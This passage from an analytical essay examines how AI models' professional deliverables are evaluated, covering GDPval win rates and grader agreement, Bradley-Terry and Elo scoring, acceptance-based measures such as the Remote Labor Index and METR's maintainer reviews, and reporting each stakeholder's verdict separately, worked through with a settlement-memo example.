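The agreement score is 1 for two identical verdicts, 0 for two opposite verdicts, and 0.5 for a tie paired with a win or a loss. Human experts averaged 70.8% agreement with each other. OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5, which averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental tool and doesn't use it to replace experts.

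Neither figure corrects for chance. Two graders choosing equally at random between win and loss would score 50%. If they also chose ties, with all three outcomes equally likely, they would score 55.6%, because ties earn half credit. With 50% as the chance level, the kappa formula gives (0.708 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.42, for the experts' 70.8% and 0.31 for the automated grader's 65.7%. The gap of five percentage points between them is about a quarter of what the experts achieved beyond chance.

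Chance agreement also rises when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o's deliverables beat the human's only 12.5% of the time. Two graders who each picked at random, choosing the human seven times out of eight and never calling a tie, would agree on 78% of verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, which they attribute to weak work being easier to tell from a professional's. That is plausible, but chance agreement may explain some of the effect. They considered the usual coefficients less applicable because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss. But Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered verdicts, so this is a weak reason to omit it.

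The experts' remaining disagreement is hard to interpret. Differences in how strict they are can't explain much of it, except over when to call a tie. Vague briefs probably can't either, since reviewers rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. That leaves the possibilities that experts disagree about what matters, weigh the same criteria differently, or judge inconsistently.

Comparative judgement can produce a very reliable scale from judges who often disagree, but only if their disagreements are random errors. Suppose one memo is better and each judge independently spots it 80% of the time. Two judges will then agree only 68% of the time, but a majority of nine will be right 98% of the time. If the lawyer and the finance director disagree because they value different things, they would still choose different memos at the hundredth reading, and more comparisons would just measure more precisely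 how many judges think like each of them.

### Two kinds of merit in one win rate

Of the two leading models in the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and Claude mainly because it hadn't fully followed the instructions. A buyer who saw only the win rates would know that Claude was ahead, but not that its lead depended partly on how graders weighed appearance against correctness.

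A further experiment shows how much appearance could affect the win rate. Black squares had appeared in more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 generated. The researchers wrote a prompt that told the model to check its work, mostly by turning pages into images and inspecting the layout. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also asked for correct content, so some of the gain may not be cosmetic. But a communications head would probably value the gain more than an auditor would.

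An evaluator can judge substance and presentation separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work. For each pair of deliverables, it asks which is more thorough, rigorous and well supported, and separately which is more professionally presented. It checks the basic requirements with a pass/fail rubric. The answers can differ. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest presentation score of any model but trails Claude Fable 5 overall. Combining the parts into an overall score still requires deciding how much each one counts, but readers who care about only one part can look up its score.

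### Turning wins into strengths

When there are more than two competitors, evaluators usually combine the results of many pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength score. The model assumes that odds multiply, so if A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1.

When that holds, one number per competitor is enough. Take any competitor as the reference, give it a strength of 1, and let every other strength s be that competitor's odds of beating the reference. The odds that i beats j are then sᵢ/sⱼ, or as a probability,

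P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Statisticians often write the strength as s = e^θ, which gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

This is Thurstone's model with a slightly different curve for the variation. Only the difference between two scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary.

To fit the model, a statistician looks for the scores that make the observed results most probable. Suppose i and j meet nᵢⱼ times and i wins wᵢⱼ of them. Raising θᵢ slightly increases the log probability of each win at the rate 1 − P(i beats j) and reduces that of each loss at the rate P(i beats j). At the best fit these effects balance, and collecting the terms over all opponents gives

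total wins of i = sum over j of nᵢⱼ × P(i beats j)

The fitted scores make each competitor's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the scores depend only on how many times each competitor won, not on which opponents it beat.

Many leaderboards express the result as Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead corresponds to 10 to 1 odds of winning. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* derives such ratings from blind comparisons on OpenAI's tasks, with AI judges in place of the experts. In July 2026, the launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) used an earlier version of this rating and gave no win rate against human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494, which implies Sol would win about 81% of their comparisons. A rating is only meaningful relative to others on the same scale, so when Artificial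 Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale in September, new ratings were no longer directly comparable with old ones.

### A cycle among the memos

The assumption that odds multiply fails for the settlement memos. If the lawyer, the finance director and the communications head each choose the memo they give the higher total, the six possible pairs have the following results.

| Pair | Lawyer | Finance director | Communications head | Majority |
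|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | B |
| C and A | A | C | C | C |
| D and A | A | D | D | D |
| D and B | D | B | D | D |
| D and C | D | D | C | D |

Leaving D aside, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Each stakeholder ranks the three consistently, but combining their rankings produces a cycle. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule based on rankings avoids every problem of this kind.

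Each of the three memos wins three of its six comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives them equal strengths and predicts that any one will beat any other half the time. But in every pair, one memo wins two of the three comparisons. A leaderboard would show a three-way tie, just as it would if nobody could tell the memos apart. An evaluator can reveal the difference by publishing the results for each pair next to the model's predictions.

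Memo D beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it wins six of its nine comparisons, while A, B and C now win four of nine each. If the others have a strength of 1, D's strength s must satisfy s/(s + 1) = 2/3, so s = 2. That puts D 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 Elo points, above the rest. D, the compromise that everyone ranks second, therefore comes first under pairwise comparison. It would have received no votes if the company had asked each stakeholder to name a favourite among the four.

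### Ties, opponents and sample size

A "win rate" can count ties in several ways. GDPval's headline figure counts them as wins, which favours the model. If two equally good competitors tie 20% of the time, each wins 40% of their comparisons and scores 60% for "wins or ties". At the same tie rate, a model that scores 50% is behind, with 30% wins and 50% losses. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% means it lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, but doesn't show how many of the rest were ties.

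The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, so an evaluator has to drop them, count each as half a win, or extend the model. Dropping them can exaggerate small differences. For example, if two AI models tie in 80 comparisons out of 100 and split the others 12 to 8, the leader's win rate is 60% without the ties and 52% if each tie counts as half a win.

A win rate depends just as much on the opponent. Memo A wins 67% of its comparisons with B but only 33% of those with C. GDPval always uses the human's deliverable as the opponent, which makes different models' scores easy to compare. But that deliverable is one professional's attempt and may not be very good. A fixed opponent also becomes less informative as models improve, because once two models both beat it nearly every time, their win rates hardly show which is stronger. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested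 replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models.

The Bradley-Terry model is supposed to correct for unequal opponents, and it does when odds multiply across pairs. When preferences form a cycle, how often each pair is compared can create a ranking by itself. Suppose the three stakeholders judge A against B twice, repeating their votes, and judge the other two pairs once. A wins five of its nine comparisons and B wins four. The fitted model puts A about 47 Elo points above B, with C in between, although nobody has changed their mind.

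Evaluators also need many comparisons. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98/√n, so a margin of five percentage points requires about 384 independent comparisons and a margin of two requires about 2,400. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model would give a margin of about 2.2 points if they were independent. But each task is used in nine comparisons, and a model that misunderstands the task may lose all nine. If each task counted as only one observation, the margin would be 6.6 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. Results for a single occupation are based on only five tasks.

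The number of pairs grows quickly when every competitor is compared with every other. Four memos make 6 pairs, but 16 AI models make 120. The Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons needed because it can estimate the gap between two AI models from their results against shared opponents, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all of them.

### What a narrow spread can mean

In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy to compare short pieces of marketing work that 16 AI models wrote for 100 brands. The pieces were either insights of under ten words or campaign ideas of under 50. Judges saw two anonymous responses in random order and, without a rubric, could choose either one, say they were too similar, or skip. They made 11,012 comparisons, covering all 120 possible pairs of models.

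The fitted scores ranged from 0.18 for DeepSeek Chat down to −0.27. A gap of 0.45 means the top model would beat the bottom one about 61% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model included as a historical baseline, trailed the group but still won a good share of its comparisons.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that the models are close enough in creativity for a buyer to prioritize things like cost, speed and safety. That follows if the models really are about equally good, but the narrow spread could have two other explanations. The judges may have been unable to reliably tell good from bad in so few words, in which case longer work might separate the models. Or the judges may have had strong but opposing tastes. If half of them preferred one model's ideas 90% of the time and the other half preferred the other's just as often, the two models would tie, even though the choice between them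 would matter a great deal to every judge.

The results by country hint at opposing tastes. Respondents in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3. It ranked lower in Australia and the United Kingdom, where DeepSeek Chat tended to do best. But the scores were also tightly clustered within each country, so nationality doesn't explain much of the narrow spread. Individual taste might, but with about 16 votes per person and 16 models, each judge saw a typical model only about twice, far too few times to show whether that judge had a steady favourite. Bhat and colleagues recommend testing models with the people who will use them, which is sensible under any of the three explanations.

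### Winning without being usable

A comparison shows which deliverable is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. If both settlement memos get the filing deadline wrong, one of them will still win. A usable memo can also lose to a slightly better one.

Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's and asked other experts how bad they were. The most common rating, at a little under half, was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and thought the model's work was better.

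This affects how to estimate time savings from the win rate. In one calculation, an expert tries GPT-5 once, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and does the whole task by hand unless the model's work beats the human's. With a win rate of 39% and an average task of 404 minutes, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12. But someone with a deadline would probably keep acceptable work. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic deliverables, at most about 18%, the expected time would fall to roughly 185 minutes. The same comparisons support either a small saving or a large one, depending on what the expert will accept. Neither calculation includes the harm from a catastrophic mistake that slips through, or allows for the possibility that the human's own deliverable was unusable.

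Better results on GDPval are also only loosely related to how much people use a model. OpenAI's economists compared the two across 19 types of business department, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the benchmark tended to increase their use of frontier models faster, but the correlation was only 0.34, which could easily arise by chance with 19 data points.

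Meeting an employer's own standard can be harder than doing well in a comparison with a professional's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capability index.

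## The case for asking whether a client would accept the work

A client who receives a settlement memo eventually uses it or sends it back. Most professional work leads to a similar decision, and evaluators can ask directly whether the client would accept the work as it stands.

Asking whether a client would accept the work lets the client weigh the criteria, as clients already do. A client who accepts a memo has decided that its legal accuracy, commercial usefulness and clarity are together good enough for the purpose, without scoring each one. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to write a rubric or weight its items. The result is also easy to interpret, since "clients would accept 40% of this model's work" is more useful to an employer than a rubric score of 0.58. And clients can reject both memos if both are bad, whereas a pairwise comparison only shows which is better.

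### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around this question, mostly from work that freelancers had already done. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, began with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. They dropped categories that involve physical labour, take a long time to show results (such as search engine optimisation) or produce work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a browser. For each of the remaining 43, they advertised a job and asked the people they hired for samples of past work. They bought 550 projects from 358 freelancers, at an average of $41 per project. Each project came with a brief, the input files and the finished deliverable, and the freelancer reported how long the work had taken and what it had cost.

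After several rounds of filtering and some additions from outside Upwork, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The largest took over 100 hours.

Graders see the brief, the input files and both deliverables, and choose one of three verdicts on the AI's work:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the human's, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
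2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the human's.

Three graders judge each deliverable independently, taking about 11 minutes each, and the majority decides. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which a model gets a 2 or a 3.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but abandoned them because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. For example, one project asks for a model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models but still looked unprofessional because its prongs were crudely rounded. A rubric written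 in advance could easily have missed this flaw.

The "reasonable client" is imaginary, since the people who originally paid for the projects play no part in the grading. Graders are told to judge how the work would be received in a professional setting and to set aside their own tastes. In practice, the human's deliverable largely defines what is reasonable, because the AI's work must match it to score a 2. That makes the test partly a comparison, like GDPval's. The scale has no clear place for work that is slightly worse than the human's but that a client would happily accept, so the automation rate may understate how much clients would accept.

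The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95.1% of the time. If each accepted a random 5%, they would agree 90.5% of the time, and the reported 94.4% would correspond to a kappa of only 0.41. Agreement will be more informative as models improve, because chance agreement falls to 52% when graders accept 40% of deliverables. But Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement between graders to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

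The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety had measured 15.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, lists 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early rise came from more favorable test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 and 24 hours, and added a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This seems fair, since human freelancers also check their work before sending it, but it means the difference between 2.5% and 15.8% isn't due to the models alone.

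Knowing which projects a client would accept also doesn't settle how much each one should count. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an automation rate of 2.1%, but the projects Sonnet completed were worth $1,280 and Grok's were worth $858. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, only 1.2% of the total value of the set, so it mostly completed cheaper projects.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't merged

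In software, evaluators can compare acceptance with a more mechanical measure. Many coding benchmarks count a change to a program as correct if it passes automated tests. But in open-source projects, maintainers, who may be volunteers or staff, decide whether to merge a change into the shared code, and they consider more than whether it passes tests.

METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the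 time the original tasks had taken. The agent had therefore done a good deal of useful work, although its acceptance rate was zero.

Those reviewers would not have had to maintain the code. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which were which. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the problem.

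METR adjusts for the fact that maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%. Models' test scores exceed their acceptance rates by 24 percentage points with this adjustment and by 35 without it. METR treats the rejections of human-written changes as noise, and some probably are, since the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. But someone with the authority to merge each of those changes had once approved it, so some rejections may reflect real disagreement between maintainers or a standard that has risen since.

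Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests attached to a change often check for that particular solution and so can fail other valid ones. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

How capable a model looks depends heavily on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on issues that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of satisfying the maintainers only on issues that take about 8 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and METR's *Notes* list no later comparison of this kind up to mid-November 2026, so current models may well do better with maintainers. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again.

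### How the threshold changes the result

METR also asked the maintainers how close each change was to being mergeable. They judged about 85% of the human-written changes to be at least 80% of the way there, and would merge 68% outright. When METR lowered the threshold for success to 80%, the unadjusted gap between the tests and the maintainers shrank from 35 points to 24, with the same reviewers and the same code.

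Suppose each of the three stakeholders in the settlement case accepts any memo whose weighted total reaches a common threshold. Moving that threshold can reverse the result.

| Threshold | Stakeholders who accept A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 7.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an acceptance threshold of 6.0, the lawyer accepts memos A (7.5) and B (6.3) but refuses C (4.2), and the other two stakeholders also each refuse one of these three. All the stakeholders accept D, which scores 7.0 with each of them. At 7.2, each stakeholder accepts only their favourite, and nobody accepts D. D is the only memo that everyone accepts at thresholds above 4.2 and up to 7.0, and the only one that nobody accepts at thresholds above 7.0 and up to 7.5. Raising the threshold from 7.0 to 7.1 therefore changes D from the best-ranked memo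 to the worst.

People also set their own thresholds. If the lawyer requires 7.2 and the others require only 6.0, the lawyer no longer accepts B or D. A, C and D are then each accepted by two people, and B by one. B comes last because the lawyer is strict, even though the lawyer prefers it to C.

The evaluator then has to decide how many acceptances are enough. If all three stakeholders must accept a memo, only D passes at a threshold of 6.0 and none passes at 7.2. If one acceptance is enough, all four memos pass at 6.0 and all but D pass at 7.2. An evaluator who asks about acceptance doesn't have to weigh legal accuracy against clarity, but still has to choose the threshold and the number of acceptances required.

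A threshold is less arbitrary if it reflects what the client would do if they rejected the work. A company with a month to spare can refuse a 7.0 and pay a specialist for something better, while one with a hearing tomorrow may accept a 6.0. An evaluator who doesn't know the client's situation can publish the number of acceptances at several thresholds, as in the table, so that readers can choose the threshold that fits their own.

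Yes/no verdicts also hide degrees of quality. At a threshold of 6.0, the lawyer's 7.5 for A and 6.3 for B each count as one acceptance. A model whose memos improve from 3.0 to 5.9 appears to have made no progress, and then another 0.1 makes all of them acceptable. Something similar may have happened on the Remote Labor Index, where the automation rate rose from 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for 5.2. The rubric score that Anthropic lists for AA-Briefcase, the benchmark of office work, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. This would make sense if many of the older model's deliverables had been just short of acceptable, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

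The usual remedy is to publish a graded measure as well. Mazeika and colleagues have graders compare pairs of AI deliverables and say which is closer to acceptable or, if both are acceptable, which is better. At launch, this gave the agents Elo scores between 411 and 509, with the human score fixed at 1,000. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, even though almost everything they made was unacceptable. Another option is to measure how much work remains before the client would accept the deliverable, as METR did with its 26-minute figure. That may be the most useful number for someone deciding whether to use a model at all, because people routinely fix a draft before they use it.

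### Whose acceptance counts

An imagined client is still a single standard, and the grader has to supply it. If a grader asks whether "a reasonable client" would accept memo A, the answer depends on whether they picture someone like the lawyer, who gives it 7.5, or someone like the finance director, who gives it 4.2, and both are reasonable. The method was supposed to leave the weights to the client, but the grader ends up setting them, and nobody can inspect them.

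Describing the client in the task removes some of this ambiguity. A brief could state that the memo is for a finance director who must decide by Friday how much money to set aside, and who will pass any legal questions to outside counsel. Graders would then be imagining the same person, and someone who disagreed with a verdict could argue about what that person needs. Graders might still guess wrong about how much a finance director cares about clarity, and the surest way to find out is to ask one.

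METR's maintainers and the Epoch AI staff in Hong's study were much closer to real clients, because they judged work on their own projects. But the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. An evaluator could instead count the work that clients actually pay for, merge or send out under their own name. Those decisions also depend on the price, the deadline and the alternatives, however. Clients also choose which tasks to give a model, so a high acceptance rate may only show that they gave it easy ones.

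Clients can also accept work because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. For a project that asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid, then discovered the problem when they opened the model to make a change. Acceptance is therefore better evidence when the client has the time and skill to check the work, or when the evaluator asks again after the client has used it.

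Even a careful client may not be the person who bears the consequences. Maintainers look after the code but don't speak for everyone who uses the software, and a landlord may approve a bathroom that a tenant in a wheelchair can't enter. Must-pass criteria can partly protect such people if whoever writes the rubric thinks of them. In the settlement case, if the lawyer is the client and the threshold is 7.2, memo A passes even though the finance director, who has to find the money for whatever it recommends, gives it 4.2.

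## The case for reporting each stakeholder's verdict separately

An evaluator who knows that the lawyer would accept memo A and the finance director would reject it can publish both verdicts. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide whose acceptance counts, and readers get information that would be lost in a combined score.

When stakeholders want different things, their average score may not match the score any of them gave. Memos A, B and C all average 6.0 across the three stakeholders, although no stakeholder gives any of them that score. Suppose a different AI model wrote each memo and the finance director wants to pick one of the models. The averages give the director no reason to prefer any of them, but the separate verdicts show that the model that wrote B is the clear choice.

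*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that overall scores on public leaderboards often hide how performance varies between subjects, groups of people and purposes. It proposes letting users set their own priorities and compare the models accordingly. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for AI judges, recommends breaking results down where appropriate. This takes little work if the evaluator has recorded who gave each score.

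### Four ways to report the memos

The table applies four kinds of report to the settlement memos, plus a fifth memo, E, that scores 6 on every criterion.

| Memo | Lawyer, finance director, communications head | Average | Gap between highest and lowest | Lowest | Does another memo beat it on every criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5, 4.2, 6.3 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 | No |
| B | 6.3, 7.5, 4.2 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 | No |
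| C | 4.2, 6.3, 7.5 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 | No |
| D | 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 | No |
| E | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | Yes, D |

For a reader who resembles one of the stakeholders, the most useful report gives each stakeholder's verdict separately and by name. Such a report becomes harder to take in as the number of AI models and stakeholder groups grows. With 16 models and ten groups, it contains 160 scores.

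Publishing the spread of scores without names takes less room and still shows that people disagree about A and agree about D. But A, B and C have the same three totals in a different order, so their spreads are identical, and a reader can see that somebody dislikes each of those memos but not who.

Reporting how much scores vary can be useful even without showing who gave each score. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, studied 67 competitions in which at least three judges scored each startup against a shared rubric. Startups whose judges disagreed more later raised more money, earned more revenue and were more likely to be sold or listed on a stock market, even when compared with startups that had the same average score. They were no more likely to fail. Gius' explanation is that competitors quickly copy an idea everybody likes, so a lasting advantage needs both supporters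 and detractors. Consistent with this, disagreement predicted success only for startups with unusual propositions. About half the sample comes from a single Arizona competition, and the explanation might apply to a product plan that rivals doubt but wouldn't carry over to all professional work. For example, a finance director's dislike of a settlement memo doesn't make it better advice.

The lowest score shows how badly a deliverable fails the person it suits least. D does best on this measure, so a company that must avoid alienating any of the three might reasonably choose it. But the comparison assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. If the finance director became stricter and took three points off every memo, the lowest scores would be 4.2 for B, 4.0 for D, 3.3 for C, 3.0 for E and 1.2 for A. That is the finance director's own ranking, so one strict marker would have decided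 the result. The measure also leaves out the other stakeholders' scores, so a memo that scored 6.9 with one stakeholder and 10 with the other two would lose to D.

The last column of the table uses only the scores on each criterion, not anyone's weights. The evaluator removes any deliverable that another one beats on every criterion and publishes the rest, which is roughly what economists call the Pareto frontier. D beats E on all three criteria, so the evaluator removes E. No stakeholder has grounds to object, because D gets a higher total than E under any weights. E is the only memo that nobody should choose, even though it has the same average as A, B and C and a higher lowest score.

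The other four memos stay, because A beats D on legal accuracy, B beats it on commercial usefulness and C beats it on clarity. With a long list of criteria, nearly every deliverable will beat each rival on something, so this rule may remove very few. It can also keep a memo that nobody would choose. If D had scored 5 on every criterion and E didn't exist, D would still stay, since A, B and C each score only 3 on something. Yet the weighted totals of A, B and C average 6.0 whatever the weights, so at least one of them would always beat D's total of 5.0.

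All four reports treat the deliverable as fixed, whereas an AI model can write a different memo for each reader. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes benchmarks that measure both how well a model does on several objectives and how well it shifts between them on request. It knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models. In the settlement case, an evaluator could ask one model for three memos, one per stakeholder, and report what each person gives the memo written for them. A model that could produce A, B and C on request would score 7.5 with everybody, which is better than D's 7.0. (This helps less if all three have to act on the same memo.)

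Some pairs of criteria don't require a trade-off, because a better draft can improve both. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) therefore advises offering a trade-off only where the objectives compete. Measurements can show which pairs compete, but the paper leaves it to the people affected to decide which trade-offs to offer.

### Business experts who don't share a scale

The best evidence on what averaging loses in professional work comes from *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,109 expert scores on 307 product ideas. Several AI systems had generated the ideas from 116 US patents in natural language processing, computer science and materials chemistry. All the experts had at least five years' experience in their field. The technical experts had also published peer-reviewed research, and the business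 experts had worked in consulting or in developing new business.

The experts used a rubric with six dimensions: specificity, technical validity, innovativeness, competitive advantage, need validity (whether companies would gain much from the product) and market size. Each score level had a written description. Everyone scored specificity first and skipped the other dimensions if the idea was too vague to judge. Technical experts also skipped innovativeness and competitive advantage if the patented technology didn't suit the idea.

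Experts agreed very little, even though they shared a rubric. In natural language processing and materials chemistry, nine of the twelve values of Krippendorff's alpha were below 0.1. The lowest was −0.28, for technical validity in materials chemistry, and the highest was 0.48, for market size in natural language processing. Innovativeness was among the dimensions with the most agreement, even though its scoring depended partly on what each expert had thought of before. An idea earned 3 out of 5 if it was "a use case I hadn't thought of".

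Experts often agreed more on which ideas were among the better ones. Hirota and colleagues took the ideas each expert had scored above that expert's median. They measured the overlap between two experts' selections by dividing the number of ideas in both by the number in at least one. Using each expert's own median removes differences in strictness, which were large for need validity and market size. But the improvement is smaller than it looks, because this overlap isn't corrected for chance. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would get about 0.33, whereas alpha is 0 at chance level.

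Hirota and colleagues then tested whether an AI judge should imitate the group or one person. They compared three designs, using four Qwen3 language models of different sizes:

- A rubric-only judge saw the rubric and no scored examples.
- A pooled-history judge also saw up to nine ideas with scores from other experts in the same field.
- A judge with one evaluator's history saw up to nine ideas with scores from the expert it was trying to match.

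The examples never came from the same patent as the idea being scored, so a judge couldn't copy an answer.

For most dimensions and model sizes, judges given one evaluator's history agreed best with that evaluator. Judges given a pooled history came second, and rubric-only judges often had an alpha near zero. The gap between individual and pooled history was wider for larger models. The judge's above-median ideas overlapped with the evaluator's, which largely rules out the possibility that some of the improvement came from learning how strict the evaluator is.

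| Dimension | Overlap with pooled history | Overlap with one evaluator's history |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.747 | 0.780 |
| Technical validity | 0.594 | 0.714 |
| Innovativeness | 0.759 | 0.715 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.718 | 0.725 |
| Need validity | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Market size | 0.567 | 0.648 |

The pooled history did better on innovativeness, perhaps because the experts' standards for it were more alike. The test was also slightly unfair to pooling, because the pooled examples excluded the target expert's own scores, which a real pool would include.

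One of the ideas shows how a pooled standard can misrepresent an expert. The idea was to take a patented method of customising software screens and use it for electronic medical records. The expert gave it 2 for innovativeness, as did the judge given that expert's history. The judge given the pooled history gave it 4, although both judges described the idea in much the same way. Hirota and colleagues attribute the 4 to a more permissive standard that "no individual evaluator necessarily holds".

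The expert panels were small, with 12 people in natural language processing, 11 in computer science and four in materials chemistry. One unusual expert in a panel of four can change the agreement figures a great deal. The study is stronger evidence for keeping experts' scores separate than for any estimate of how much experts in these fields disagree.

Pooling can also make AI judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when people disagree among themselves, an AI judge compared with their pooled score often appears to match or surpass them.

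### Shared standards and taste in creative work

Evaluators can also separate verdicts by criterion and by stage of the work. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* for five creative fields: landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. They divided the work into ideation, mockup and refinement. A designer first looks for a promising direction, then develops it into a definite design, and finally makes small corrections to something nearly finished.

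The benchmark's 28 evaluators were independent creative professionals from 13 countries. For each prompt, they compared the outputs of four unnamed AI models in pairs and chose the one they preferred, without a rubric. They then rated each output from 1 to 5 for adherence to the prompt, usability and visual appeal, and explained their views in writing. Hopkins and colleagues report about 15,000 judgements: 5,940 comparisons, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 comments. The released data contains only 3,174 comparisons, possibly because Hopkins and colleagues counted each comparison twice, once for each model.

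The team comes from Contra, which runs a network of freelance creative professionals. The company gains commercially if AI developers conclude that they need many professionals' opinions and can't rely on one quality score. It describes its Contra Labs arm as a data and evaluation lab that works with leading AI labs. Contra Labs cites the benchmark on *Creative Human Data*, a page where it offers those labs professionals' feedback for training their models. The dataset is public, so others can check the analysis.

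Hopkins and colleagues distinguish "convergence", where professionals apply a shared standard, from "divergence", where their tastes legitimately differ. They report that evaluators agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. One evaluator found an advertising image "editorial and stylish" while another found it cheap, and its scores for visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4. All the evaluators gave another model's image for the same prompt the same score for prompt adherence. Judging by their comments, evaluators seem to have first ruled out unusable work, then considered how well the rest followed the prompt, and used visual appeal to decide when the options were close.

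Agreement also changed between phases, and the direction varied by field. The study measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the judges rank the outputs identically and 0 when there is no overall agreement among their rankings.

| Field | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

Between ideation and refinement, evaluators of advertising images increasingly discussed things they could check. Typography, for example, rose from 3% of mentions to about 34%. For landing pages, evaluators shifted toward personal preference because all four models produced pages that worked by the refinement stage.

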